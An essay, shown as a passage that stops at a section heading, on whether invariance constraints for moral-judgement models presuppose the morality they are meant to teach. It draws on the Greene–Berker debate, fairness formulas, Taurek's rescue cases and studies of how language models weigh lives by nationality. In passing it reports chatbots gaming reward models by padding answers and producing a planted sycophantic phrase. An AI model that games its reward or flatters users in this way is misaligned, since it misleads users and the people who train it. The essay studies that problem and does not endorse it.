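# Does choosing what a model should ignore presuppose the morality it is meant to learn?

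## What it means to tell a model that a factor should not matter

Researchers can train a machine-learning model to make moral judgements from human examples. People read short descriptions of what somebody did and record whether it was right. These recorded judgements are called labels, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match them. The labels reflect everything that influenced the people who gave them, including influences a designer may not want the model to inherit. Some techniques train a model to ignore a chosen factor even though the labels vary with it. It is an open question whether a designer can choose that factor without already relying on the morality the labels were meant to teach.

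Suppose a man breaks a promise to help a colleague move house so that he can drive someone to a medical appointment. Of 100 judges, 70 approve when the passenger is his brother, but only 40 when the passenger is a stranger. The numbers are invented, but people do lean this way in some settings. *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* describes an experiment, with no broken promise, in which people rated helping a relative as morally better than helping a stranger when the agent had to choose. The ratings went the other way when the agent's job called for impartiality, as when a professor chooses which of two students to meet.

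A designer with labels like these must decide whether the model should reproduce the 30-point gap. If she does nothing, it will. If she closes the gap, she is treating kinship as a nuisance variable, a factor she has decided should make no difference to the model's verdict. The judges only recorded what they thought about the brother and the stranger, and none of them told her to close the gap.

### The definition

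Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this kind of declaration into a formal condition. A model f is counterfactually invariant to a variable Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) for all values z, z' of Z.

Here f is the model, which takes a description X of a case and returns a verdict, such as a probability of approval. Z is the nuisance variable, in the example the passenger's relation to the driver, and z and z' are any two values it can take, such as "brother" and "stranger". X(z) is the description as it would have been if Z had taken the value z, with all else left fixed. The equation requires f to return the same verdict for X(z) and X(z').

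X(z) includes every change that Z would have made to the text, not just one swapped word. Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant model can use only the part of the input that Z does not affect. In their example, an enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed product review, which other customers find more helpful, so a model that predicts helpfulness and is invariant to enthusiasm cannot use that added detail. Likewise, if the brother depends on the driver for lifts because they are related, a model that is invariant to kinship cannot use that dependence either.

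A model can also satisfy the condition by returning the same verdict on every case, which makes it invariant to everything, including the factors that should matter. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether language models still list the same morally relevant features when the prompt contains distracting material. It notes that generic, template-like answers would score as perfectly invariant on its measure while showing no sensitivity.

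The equation does not determine which factor Z should be. Veitch and colleagues informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something "that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". They leave it to each analyst to judge, before applying the mathematics, which dependencies are spurious for the intended use.

### Three ways to impose it

An invariance constraint is a training requirement or penalty that pushes a model towards counterfactual invariance. The simplest kind adds to the training data. For each case, the designer writes a copy in which only the nuisance variable changes, and gives both the same label. A brother case that a judge approved of gains a stranger copy marked "approve", a stranger case that a judge condemned gains a brother copy marked "disapprove", and the gap disappears. If the original data has equal numbers of brother and stranger cases, a model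 that fits the enlarged data well will put approval at 55 per cent for both. With three brother cases for every stranger case, the figure is 62.5 per cent. So the constraint makes the verdict the same for brother and stranger, but which verdict they get depends on how many cases of each kind somebody happened to collect.

A second way keeps the labels unchanged and penalises differences in output. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) describes one version, called counterfactual logit pairing. A logit is the raw score that a classifier computes before converting it into a probability. Training minimises the usual prediction error plus λ times the average absolute difference between the logits of each text and its twin, where λ is a number that the designer sets. At λ = 0 the model copies the judges' gap, and a very large λ closes it. A moderate λ leaves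 part of the gap, so in the promise case the designer is choosing how much a brother counts. The designer can also restrict which twins the procedure generates, to avoid forcing equality on pairs that ought to differ, but then someone has to decide which pairs those are.

Twins are often hard to write, so Veitch and colleagues offer a penalty that needs only a record of Z for each example. It penalises the model when the distribution of its scores differs between brother cases and stranger cases, as measured by a statistical distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Depending on how the data arose, the right comparison is either between all brother cases and all stranger cases or between those that received the same label. The two requirements generally conflict, and enforcing the wrong one may fail to produce invariance or may discard more information than necessary. Even the right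 one is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. For example, a model that scored brother cases higher in private life and lower in public office could produce matching distributions overall even though kinship changed every verdict.

The third way works on the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it converts a text into before scoring it. The designer trains a second network, the adversary, to guess Z from those numbers, and trains the model to make the adversary fail. If no adversary can tell brother cases from stranger cases, the verdict cannot depend on the difference. Veitch and colleagues mention adversarial methods as a substitute for their MMD penalty.

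Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, give the adversary a different target. They object that earlier methods need a list of spurious variables, and that nobody can anticipate every one. Their model splits the representation into a "causal" part, which feeds the score, and a "non-causal" part. The adversary tries to predict the human preference from the non-causal part, and training removes from that part whatever lets it succeed. Length and sycophancy are used only later, to test the result. The method therefore needs no list, but what counts as causal depends on the labels. If judges favour brothers, kinship predicts the labels, and the objective as written assigns whatever predicts the labels to the causal part.

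### Who writes the list

Yang and colleagues study reward models, which score a chatbot's answers as a human rater would. A developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores. The reward model learns from labels that record which of two answers a rater preferred. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, for example, so a chatbot can raise its score by padding its answers. Most recent uses of invariance constraints on human judgements have been in reward models, and three papers from 2025 and 2026 differ in where the list of things to ignore comes from.

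Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a language model to generate five attributes of a good answer to each question, with weights that sum to one. The language model then rewrites answers to be better or worse on one attribute at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. To teach the reward model to ignore everything else, the procedure pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, on the reasoning that neither has any merit there, so their remaining differences should not affect the score. Srivastava and colleagues stress that they never specify a spurious factor, but they do have to trust the five attributes. Their introduction gives formatting and response length as examples of spurious attributes. Yet in their worked example, a request for a table of two causes of global warming, the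 language model lists "Format" with weight 0.15 and "Conciseness" with weight 0.1 among the attributes that count. This is defensible, since the user did ask for a table, but it means that the language model's output determines whether a property counts as relevant, and the same property can be relevant for one question and spurious for another.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a hand-written list of factors that should not matter, in the form of rules for rewriting answers. The rules strip headings and bullet points, cut redundant length and repeated sentences, and replace confident, flattering or template-like phrases with neutral wording. If the reward model's preference shifts a lot after a rewrite, the method gives that training example less weight. This is a softer intervention than a constraint, since the rewritten answers never serve as extra labels. The rules for mathematics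 and code are cautious, and every number must survive the rewrite. Conversation and safety examples get the general rules, including the changes to tone, with a check that at least 55 per cent of the word units overlap. On the safety portion of one benchmark, the score of the smaller of the two models rose from 80.5 to 88.7. This gain shows closer agreement with the benchmark's own preferred answers, so it cannot establish that tone was irrelevant.

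In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) target attributes that they specify in advance: length, sycophancy, certain topic words in reviews, and demographic terms. They sort the training examples into bins by the chosen attribute and apply the MMD penalty between bins. To test the method on sycophancy, they planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the preferred answer 80 per cent of the time. A chatbot trained with an ordinary reward model produced the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.67 per cent of test prompts. With the better of their two penalties, the figure fell to 19.78 per cent. The constraint therefore does what its designer wants, but it depends on her beliefs about what should matter. Wang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that by the "true" causal structure the method seeks, they mean what the user believes to be true.

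Some entries on these lists, such as bullet points, seem to have no moral significance, but tone can matter. A medical guess stated with certainty misleads the patient, and an apology in neutral wording may no longer be an apology. If someone applied the same tone rule to descriptions of conduct, it could erase the difference between a man who breaks his promise with regret and one who does it with contempt. Ignoring sycophancy serves honesty, which is already a value. The demographic terms are openly moral. In one test question, Wang and colleagues ask whether a patient of a given age, race and gender should have priority for a kidney transplant, and they count any effect of the three as discrimination. Few people would defend an effect of race, but many would want to argue about age. Evaluations of moral judgement can declare a factor irrelevant in the title itself, as in *Are Language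 Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), where the researchers decide which added material is irrelevant and then measure how far it moves the verdicts.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, found the same dependence on the developer across 65 machine-learning works. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. Machine-learning researchers, they argue, call a correlation spurious when it is irrelevant to the task, fails to hold on new data, is one a human would not use, or does harm. These standards give different results when applied to the brother. Human judges do use kinship, so it is not spurious by the standard of what a human would use. If judges elsewhere share the preference, it also holds on new data. Whether it is harmful depends on the moral question of whether favouring a brother wrongs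 the stranger.

### The objection, and how strong it is

These observations suggest an argument against the whole procedure.

1. To impose an invariance constraint, a designer must pick out what the model will ignore, either by naming it or by naming everything that counts.
2. The judges respond to the factor itself, so a model that fits their labels will respond to it too.
3. The constraint therefore overrides some of what the judges said, and the designer needs a reason for that.
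4. The reason has to be that the factor is morally irrelevant, i.e. that it makes no difference to what is right, whatever it does to people's judgements.
5. That a factor is morally irrelevant is a moral claim.
6. So the designer relies on a moral claim that she did not get from the labels, before the model has learned any morality from them.

Premise 2 sets aside an easier situation, in which the judges are indifferent to kinship and the brother cases in a dataset happen to involve more serious illnesses. A designer can check for this by showing judges the same description with the passenger swapped at random. If their verdicts do not change, removing the correlation is ordinary statistics and the objection does not arise. Premise 4 looks the most open to attack, because there may be reasons to discount an influence on a judge that do not assume anything about what is right.

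How serious this conclusion is depends on what moral content the choice of exclusions contains. The weakest claim is that it contains some, which a designer could accept just as a doctor accepts that choosing what to measure involves a view about health. A stronger claim is that it contains a whole moral theory, so that fixing the exclusions in effect fixes the verdicts. The procedure would be circular if the choice contained the very thing the model was meant to learn, which can happen even without a whole theory. For example, a designer who excludes kinship has answered her own question before training begins if she wants to know when loyalty excuses a broken promise, but not if she wants to know how people weigh promises against medical need.

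The dispute also depends on the difference between imposing irrelevance and discovering it. A designer imposes irrelevance when she fixes the factor beforehand and no pattern in the labels could have changed her decision. For a procedure to discover irrelevance, it must have been able to reach the opposite result, and the evidence that decided the result must not have been selected with the answer in mind. Wang and colleagues impose irrelevance, as do Liu and colleagues. Srivastava and colleagues leave the decision to a language model, whose list could have been different but reflects a judgement of relevance acquired from its training.

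There are three competing views on whether a moral model can discover anything in this sense. The first is that calling a factor irrelevant is always a moral judgement, even when it rests on a debunking argument, which claims that a belief is unjustified because of what causes people to hold it. The second is that some exclusions assume so little that people with opposed moral theories could all accept them. The third is that a model can learn what is irrelevant from the judges, through what they say about kinds of factor or through which patterns in their verdicts stay the same across conditions.

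## The case that calling a factor irrelevant is already a moral judgement

Philosophers had this dispute about brain scans before it arose about training data. In the 2000s the psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer argued that experiments on moral judgement give us reason to distrust a large class of moral intuitions, because those intuitions respond to morally irrelevant factors. The philosopher Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the experiments contribute nothing to that conclusion, which rests on a moral judgement about which factors count. If he is right, a designer who makes a model treat the brother and the stranger alike relies on much the same kind of judgement.

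### The argument from morally irrelevant factors

The experiments used pairs of stories like these. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. In the switch case, you can hit a switch that diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one workman. In the footbridge case, you are standing above the track next to a very large stranger, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him in front of it. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing, although in both cases one person dies and five live.

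Approving of the switch fits consequentialist theories, which judge an act by its outcome. Refusing to push fits deontological theories, on which some acts are wrong even when they would produce a better outcome. Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered about twenty "personal" dilemmas, in which the harm is up close as on the footbridge, and about twenty "impersonal" ones. Regions that researchers associate with emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas, and regions that they associate with abstract reasoning were more active during the impersonal ones. Greene's team concluded that emotion drives the deontological verdicts and that something closer to calculation drives the consequentialist ones.

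Even if emotional responses produce deontological verdicts, it does not follow that anyone should distrust those verdicts. Berker rejects the argument that the responses are prone to error because they are mental shortcuts. Psychologists can call a shortcut in probability judgements sloppy, he argues, because they already know the right answers, whereas people disagree about the right answers in ethics.

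The version he takes seriously has two premises and two conclusions, lightly paraphrased here.

P1. The emotional processing behind deontological intuitions responds to whatever makes a dilemma personal rather than impersonal.

P2. Whatever makes a dilemma personal rather than impersonal is morally irrelevant.

C1. So the emotional processing behind deontological intuitions responds to morally irrelevant factors.

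C2. So deontological intuitions, unlike consequentialist ones, have no genuine normative force.

Experiments can support P1. P2 is a relevance judgement, which concerns whether a kind of factor should count at all, rather than a case verdict, which concerns what is right in one particular case. Singer defends P2 by asking why it should matter that a killer used a method available a million years ago rather than one invented in the last two centuries. All three writers agree that a brain scan cannot establish P2. Berker counts it in the argument's favour that its moral premise is explicit, but he thinks this premise ruins the argument.

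### Berker's four worries

His first worry is that P1 may be false. Greene's team had counted a dilemma as personal if the act would probably cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and would do more than deflect an existing threat. The philosopher Frances Kamm had already described a counterexample. Five people sit on a turntable in the trolley's path, and you can push the turntable to move them out of the way, but it will crush a bystander. The case meets all three criteria, yet Kamm judges that you may push. Greene conceded that the criteria do not work, which left open what the deontological verdicts respond to.

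The second worry is that the factor, once identified, may no longer look irrelevant. It is easy to agree that being "up close and personal" makes no moral difference, but harder to say the same of the difference between starting a new threat that seriously injures someone and redirecting an existing one. Berker accuses Greene of a "shell game" for sorting the dilemmas by the technical description and then judging relevance by the loose one.

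The third worry is about the step from C1 to C2, which favours one set of intuitions over the other. Even if deontological intuitions respond to something irrelevant, consequentialist ones may fail to respond to something relevant. A deontologist could say, for instance, that consequentialist intuitions don't reflect the separateness of persons, the idea that a benefit to one person does not make up for a loss to another. The two sides are then back to arguing about which factors matter, as they were before the brain-imaging research.

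Berker considers the fourth worry the most pressing. Deleting the word "emotional" from P1 and C1 leaves the argument just as plausible, so the scans add nothing to it. The argument then rests on a claim about which factor people respond to and a judgement that this factor does not matter. In a footnote, he asks whether researchers should next scan people making that judgement to find out whether to trust it, then scan whoever evaluates the result, and so on without end.

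These worries lead Berker to charge that Greene must already have solved the trolley problem, which is to find a morally relevant difference that would justify approving of the switch and condemning the push. To discard the verdict about the footbridge, Greene has to say exactly which features produce it and then show that those features do not matter, which is most of the original problem. The scans therefore don't provide the shortcut they seemed to offer, which was to drop that verdict and more easily find a principle that fits the rest. Berker adds that Greene's task is harder than the original in that he needs a separate principle for each of the two sets of verdicts, but easier in that these principles only have to describe what people respond to, not justify it.

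### The same argument about labels

The reasoning behind an invariance constraint has the same structure.

1. The judges' labels vary with whether the passenger is the driver's brother.
2. Whether he is the driver's brother is morally irrelevant in these cases.
3. So the labels partly reflect a morally irrelevant factor.
4. So the model should return the same verdict for the brother and the stranger.

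A dataset can support the first premise, and an experiment that swaps the passenger at random can support it very well, but neither is evidence for or against the second. With 10,000 judges instead of 100, the designer would measure the 30-point gap more precisely. But the gap would be the same whether or not the judges were right to count a brother for more, and it is an error only if the second premise is true.

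Berker's first worry is less serious for a designer than for Greene, who had to work out which of many differences between two stories people were responding to. The designer chooses the factor and can vary it on its own. The second worry may be more serious for her. A bare blood tie can look irrelevant, but a model that is counterfactually invariant to kinship also ignores whatever else kinship changes in the description, such as a promise the driver made to their mother to look after his brother. A designer who asks only whether a blood tie matters, and then removes all of this, is also playing the shell game.

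There is also a gap between steps 3 and 4. If kinship should not matter, either the 70 per cent who approved in the brother's case were too lenient or the 60 per cent who did not approve in the stranger's case were too harsh, and we cannot tell which from the argument. Both groups may also have overlooked something, such as how badly the driver let his colleague down. An invariance constraint would not correct that oversight, because it only removes factors that judges respond to.

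### Greene's reply

Greene (2010), in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, a work in progress, accepts that he needs a moral premise that science cannot supply. He argues that the science still matters, using the death penalty as an example. Research indicates that a defendant's race influences juries in capital cases. If we add that juries ought to treat race as irrelevant, it follows that some of their decisions are unfair. The argument fails without the moral premise, but almost everyone already accepts that premise, and they learn from the research that something is wrong. Someone who was sure that jurors in her state could never be so unfair would have to change her mind.

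Greene thinks the trolley cases work the same way, and he has better evidence for this than the scans. In a 2009 experiment, he and his colleagues asked separate groups about four versions of the footbridge case.

| How the agent kills the stranger | Share who approve |
|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | 59% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch further away | 63% |

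Approval nearly doubles when the agent no longer pushes the victim. Greene attributes the difference to what he calls "personal force", though the same study found that people also respond to whether the death is a means or a side effect. His moral premise is now only that personal force makes no difference to whether such a killing is acceptable. He says "nearly all of us share" this premise, including deontologists, so he denies that he is begging the question. He concludes only that judgements about trolley cases are at least somewhat unreliable.

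Berker objected that some participants in this study were not certain that the killing would save the five, so not everyone was judging the same case. Greene replies that his team measured and controlled for these expectations, which reduced the difference between the standard switch and footbridge cases by only about 10 per cent. A designer needs a similar check, since a judge may approve in the brother's case only because she assumes that he is more seriously ill.

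The two are closer on the moral premise than their exchange suggests. Berker had written that no reasonable philosopher would think it matters whether one harms someone with bare hands or from a distance, but he doubted that so crude a distinction could explain deontological verdicts. The 2009 figures show that it only partly explains them, because 37 per cent of people did not approve even when the agent only operated a distant switch, which involves no personal force.

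The figures also don't settle which verdict is right. A deontologist who accepts that pushing is irrelevant can restore consistency by condemning the trapdoor as firmly as the push. Greene argues that the effect counts against deontology in particular, because people who consider only the number of deaths will give the same answer whenever that number is the same, so their reasoning cannot produce the effect. This answers only half of Berker's third worry. It shows that this irrelevant factor does not affect consequentialist reasoning, but the deontologist's complaint was that such reasoning leaves out relevant factors, and considering only the number of deaths would leave out any other factor that is relevant. Greene allows that deontology could be correct and our intuitions just a poor guide to it.

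For his wider case against deontology, Greene (2014), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, uses a different kind of premise, the No Cognitive Miracles Principle, which Lott (2016) sets out and criticises in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*. The principle is that we ought to rely less on automatic emotional responses and more on conscious reasoning when we face moral problems of which we have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience, because good instincts about such problems would be a miracle. It does not imply that any factor is irrelevant, so Berker's complaint about P2 does not apply to it directly, but it also gives a designer nothing to put on her list of things to ignore. At most, it gives her a reason to put less weight on quick verdicts about unfamiliar situations, and a brother needing a lift to the doctor is a familiar situation.

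Greene's 2014 paper also tries to show that science can challenge people's values, not just help apply them. Suppose that siblings who grew up apart become lovers and take precautions against having children. Greene says we should not condemn them if our urge to do so comes from an emotional response that evolved to prevent birth defects, which are not a special issue here, and we have no other reason to condemn them. Lott replies that the evolutionary explanation makes no difference. If some value or standard justifies the condemnation, the origin of the condemnation does not matter, and if none does, we should probably stop condemning them whatever the origin.

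That seems right for someone looking for a justification, but less so for someone who treats the feeling that an act is wrong as evidence that it is wrong. Anyone who trains a model on moral labels treats such feelings as evidence, and could in principle learn something from their origins.

### Varying with a factor and treating it as a reason

Locke (2020), in *The Normative Significance of Cognitive Science Reconsidered*, thinks that Greene's results establish less than P1 and P2 suggest. At best they show that some deontological judgements are sensitive to factors we consider irrelevant, which is not enough to undermine those judgements. The judgements would be in doubt if cognitive science found that people treat such a factor as a reason for them and we independently considered the factor irrelevant.

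The promise case shows why this matters for labels. Two judges might both approve of breaking the promise when the passenger is a brother and disapprove when he is a stranger. The first thinks that being someone's brother is a reason to break a promise for him. The second reads the story about the brother more attentively, notices that the appointment is urgent, and approves because of the urgency, but she skims the story about the stranger and misses it. Kinship changes both judges' verdicts, but only the first judge treats it as a reason. The second judge approves for a good reason, and her mistake is overlooking that reason in the stranger's case.

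Their labels are identical, and counterfactual invariance is defined only by whether the output changes, so a constraint treats the two judges alike. If it pulls the second judge's verdicts towards a compromise, it partly discards the better of the two. To tell the judges apart, the designer would have to ask for their reasons or vary the urgency separately. She would still have to decide whether the first judge is wrong about brothers. So applying Locke's distinction takes more empirical evidence and still requires a moral premise.

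### Who counts as similar

Research on algorithmic fairness has run into the same problem. One approach, individual fairness, starts from the principle that an algorithm should treat similar people similarly. Fleisher, in *What’s Fair about Individual Fairness?*, examines the standard formula for it, which requires that

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

Here M is the algorithm, and Mx is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible outcomes for person x. D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are, and d measures how different the two people are for the purposes of the task. In Fleisher's example, two college applicants have similar grades and test scores and went to the same school, but one comes from a less wealthy family. If wealth does not count, d is about 0.01. An algorithm that gives one applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7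 fails the test, because D is then 0.2, which is greater than d.

An invariance constraint is a special case of this formula. If a designer sets d to zero between the brother's case and the stranger's, D must also be zero, so the verdicts must match. Whether they must match therefore depends on how the designer chose d.

Fleisher shows this with two universities. The first trains its algorithm on past decisions that favoured white applicants. The preference predicts success accurately because racism at the university harms Black students' results. The second adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so that a Black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each algorithm satisfies the formula for some choice of d. Fleisher thinks the second university's policy is clearly at least better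 than the first's, but this judgement doesn't follow from the formula, and somebody has to make it before choosing d. Philosophers have likewise long objected that the maxim "treat like cases alike" is empty until someone says which cases are alike.

Some researchers hope to learn d from human judges instead of choosing it themselves, since people can often recognise similar cases without being able to state a rule. Fleisher objects that averaging over many judges removes random errors but not a bias that they share. If most judges favour brothers, a distance learned from them will put the brother and the stranger far apart. He still considers the method useful once people have made their moral judgements, because the distance can combine many of those judgements and help detect decisions that conflict with them.

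He also discusses a method that requires the same result when only a protected feature such as race changes, a requirement close to counterfactual invariance. This method can never count affirmative action as fair. Almost everyone agrees that race should not affect a verdict of guilt, but people seriously disagree about whether it may affect university admission. So a designer has to judge whether race is irrelevant to the decision the model will make, and cannot just take "race is irrelevant" from a list of agreed moral truths.

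### A moral premise, a moral theory or a circle

Berker and Fleisher make a good case for the weakest version of the objection. Evidence that judges respond to a factor cannot also show that they are wrong to do so, and a designer who removes the factor's influence normally relies on a moral premise of her own. Berker allows one exception. If a moral intuition rested on the same confusion as some blunder in logic or mathematics, we should discount it because of that confusion, not because of a view about what matters morally. He insists, though, that a brain scan could at most hint at where to look for the confusion.

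Neither of them shows that the premise must contain a whole moral theory. Greene's reply is convincing here, since a deontologist and a consequentialist can both agree that pushing someone is no worse in itself than dropping him through a trapdoor. But Greene also hopes, and expects, that once science has revealed every factor that pushes us away from consequentialism, we will regard all of them as irrelevant. A designer who excluded such factors one by one, each for a reason that seemed modest, could end up with a model that responds only to the number of deaths.

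Whether the charge of circularity holds depends on how she describes what she excludes. If she excludes "whatever makes people treat the footbridge differently from the switch", she has answered the trolley problem before training begins, as Berker says. If she excludes only personal force, the model has to give the same verdict on the push and the trapdoor, but it still has to learn from the labels whether that verdict is yes or no.

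## Kinship, victim identity and numbers: what ignoring each one commits a model to

A model that ignores personal force still has to learn from the labels whether killing one person to save five is acceptable. When a designer excludes kinship or the number of victims, the model can have much less left to learn from the labels. Suppose a woman has a boat and time for one trip before the tide covers two rocks. Her brother is on one and two strangers are on the other. All three are the same age, she has promised nothing to anyone, and whoever she leaves behind will drown. A model trained on judgements about rescues has to recommend which rock she should go to.

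If the model ignores kinship, it must give the same answer when another stranger takes the brother's place. The choice is then between saving one stranger and saving two, with no other difference. If the judges prefer to save more people, the model will recommend saving the two.

A model that ignores the number of people but not kinship must give the same answer whether there is one stranger on the second rock or a thousand. If the judges favour relatives, the model will recommend her brother over one stranger, and therefore also over a thousand.

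If the model ignores both, the choice is between one stranger and another. Nothing it may use distinguishes the two rocks, so it must recommend each with the same probability. The two probabilities add up to 1, so each is 0.5, whatever the judges think.

If the model ignores neither kinship nor numbers, its answer depends on how much the judges care about each. If they treat a brother as worth w strangers, the model recommends saving him over two strangers when w is greater than 2.

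| Kinship | Number of people | Verdict | Moral view it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Counted | Save the two strangers | Utilitarianism, which gives everyone's welfare equal weight |
| Counted | Counted | Weigh the tie against the extra life | Common-sense morality, with duties to family and to strangers |
| Ignored | Ignored | Toss a coin | The view that each person should get an equal chance |
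| Counted | Ignored | Save the brother | Unconditional family loyalty |

These are resemblances in one case, and a model that saves the two strangers might still condemn lies that a utilitarian would allow. But a designer who wanted to learn from the judges whom to rescue can no longer learn most of the answer after excluding kinship, and can learn none of it after excluding both kinship and numbers.

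### Kinship and the agent's role

The case for ignoring kinship starts from the idea that a man's life is worth no more because he is somebody's brother. Henry Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's. Singer argued in 1972 that if we can prevent something very bad with little sacrifice, we must do so whether the victim is a neighbour's child or a stranger on another continent. Natural selection may explain why people feel that kin matter more, but that doesn't settle whether they are right.

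Impartialists still allow parents to favour their children. Sidgwick thought that people usually do more good by looking after those whose needs they know and whom they love. So an impartial theory can recommend favouring relatives, and a designer who accepts such a theory could make her model worse by the theory's standards if she forced every verdict to ignore kinship. Before making the model ignore kinship, she would have to pick out the situations in which favouring a relative does no wider good, which may include the choice between the rocks.

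Defenders of partiality think this gets the reason wrong. Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save either his wife or another person in danger. Williams thought that if the man's motive is that she is his wife and that saving one's wife is permissible in such situations, he has had "one thought too many". This is an objection to the man's motive, since an impartial theory could also imply that he should save her. A model that returns only verdicts has no motives to criticise. The example also has only one person on each side, so it cannot show that a wife outweighs two strangers.

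Samuel Scheffler's argument applies more directly to verdicts. He holds that valuing a relationship for its own sake is partly a matter of seeing the other person's needs as giving you special reasons to act. On this view, someone who gave her brother's needs no more weight than anyone else's would not be valuing him as a brother. Niko Kolodny has asked which relationships justify partiality, since friendship and family seem to do so and a shared race does not. Kinship includes a half-brother the woman has never met and excludes a friend of thirty years, so a designer who decides only whether the model should ignore kinship skips Kolodny's question.

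These writers defend agent-relative reasons, which depend on who is acting. Parfit (1978) writes in *Innumerate Ethics*, "It is to my children that I ought to give priority." Counting kinship therefore doesn't require the model to value the brother's life above a stranger's. If the stranger's sister had the boat, she would have the same reason to save the stranger. The designer can check whether a model has learned this by changing only who is in the boat.

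It also matters whether the tie creates a duty or only a permission. *Taurek's Three Arguments*, a set of lecture notes, distinguishes a mother, a child or a patient, who may have a right to your help, from somebody you just know and like. On the common-sense view in the notes, you owe it to your mother to rescue her even if you could save six others instead, while you may be permitted to save an acquaintance but don't owe it to him. Judges who record only "approve" or "disapprove" will approve in both cases, so a model trained on their labels cannot learn to tell the duty from the permission.

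Whether it is wrong to favor family or friends can depend on the agent's role. A judge who gives his brother a lighter sentence for being his brother is corrupt, but people expect a father to spend his wages on his own children even when other children are needier. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, describes a Coast Guard captain evacuating an island during a volcanic eruption, with many people at the north end and a few at the south end. If the captain goes south first because his friends are there, people will say that he has breached his duty, but most would not say so of a private citizen who did the same in his own boat. Taurek's explanation is that the captain's ship does not belong to him alone and that everyone in danger has an equal claim to it.

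A designer could write this into the constraint:

f(X(z), r) = f(X(z'), r) for every role r in R.

This adds the agent's role, r, to the earlier condition for ignoring kinship. R is the set of roles that call for impartiality. If R is empty, there is no constraint, and if it contains every role, the model always ignores kinship. Judges and Coast Guard captains belong in R, but parents at home do not. By Taurek's reasoning, software that allocates public ambulances also belongs in R.

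She still has to decide whether partiality is acceptable in harder roles, such as a doctor whose regular patient arrives at the same time as a stranger. She could let the judges decide, since the participants in *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* already distinguished private from impartial roles. But she would then rely on their judgement about when partiality is acceptable, and she wanted the constraint because she distrusted their partiality.

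### Nationality and race

"Who the victim is" can refer to a characteristic such as race or nationality, or to whether anyone has determined which person the victim is. A designer can exclude one without excluding the other.

Excluding race from rescue decisions is among the least controversial moral premises, and people who disagree about whether numbers matter can agree on it. *Correspondence* contains letters about Taurek's article, along with a contribution by Parfit (1979). Another writer there thought ethics at least partly innumerate, but agreed with Elizabeth Anscombe that a group's belonging to a hated racial minority is a bad reason to choose another group over it.

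Nationality is less simple because it can affect what someone is obliged to do. Taurek imagines an army doctor who can save either five American soldiers or one foreign friend, and assumes that the doctor's preference for his friend does not cancel his obligation to the soldiers. That obligation comes from the doctor's job, so it doesn't imply that American lives are worth more, and an aid agency has no such obligation to Americans.

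Language models may already respond to nationality when nobody has asked them to. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly made models choose between two outcomes, then worked out how much utility each outcome would need to have for the choices to make sense. For N lives in country X they fitted the curve

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X.

The number a_X measures how steeply utility rises with the number of lives, and b_X is the utility of a single life, because ln(1) = 0. In simplified form, the number n of American lives that equals one Japanese life is the solution of a_US ln(n) + b_US = b_Japan, which is

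n = exp((b_Japan − b_US) / a_US).

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the answer was roughly 10. The model also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States.

Such figures need care because, under the formula, a ratio of 10 could come from a strong response to nationality or from a weak one in a model that hardly responds to numbers. Suppose, using invented values, that b_Japan is 0.5 higher than b_US. If a_US is 1, one Japanese life equals about 1.65 American lives. If a_US is 0.217, it equals 10. To remove the effect of nationality, a designer would have to make both a and b the same for every country.

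Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, objected that the forced choice may produce the ranking. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "No preference" in every comparison. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, its answers again ranked the countries. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found something similar for preferences more generally. When 24 language models could answer that two options were equal or that it depended, they did so for 48.2 to 100 per cent of the questions about their stated preferences.

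This criticism weakens the finding but doesn't refute it. A model that was indifferent between countries would choose at random when forced to, and no ranking would appear. The forced answers therefore suggest that nationality has some influence on GPT-4o's output. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of fitting curves, so they did not re-estimate the ratio of 10. Mazeika and colleagues had also expected that the model might deny any preference when asked directly.

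Newer results cast doubt on a single exchange rate. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices with no surrounding task and while they were supposedly writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed. But for outcomes about human life in different regions, 24 per cent of the comparisons between contexts showed a statistically significant change in rank, compared with 7 per cent for world events such as nuclear war. The rate at which a model traded money for a life varied by a median factor of 1.89. These rates are ratios of utilities, so they are not directly comparable with the figure of 10 lives. A designer who removes the influence of nationality in plain questions therefore has to check whether it returns when the model is doing a task such as writing a Reddit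 post.

### Identified and statistical victims

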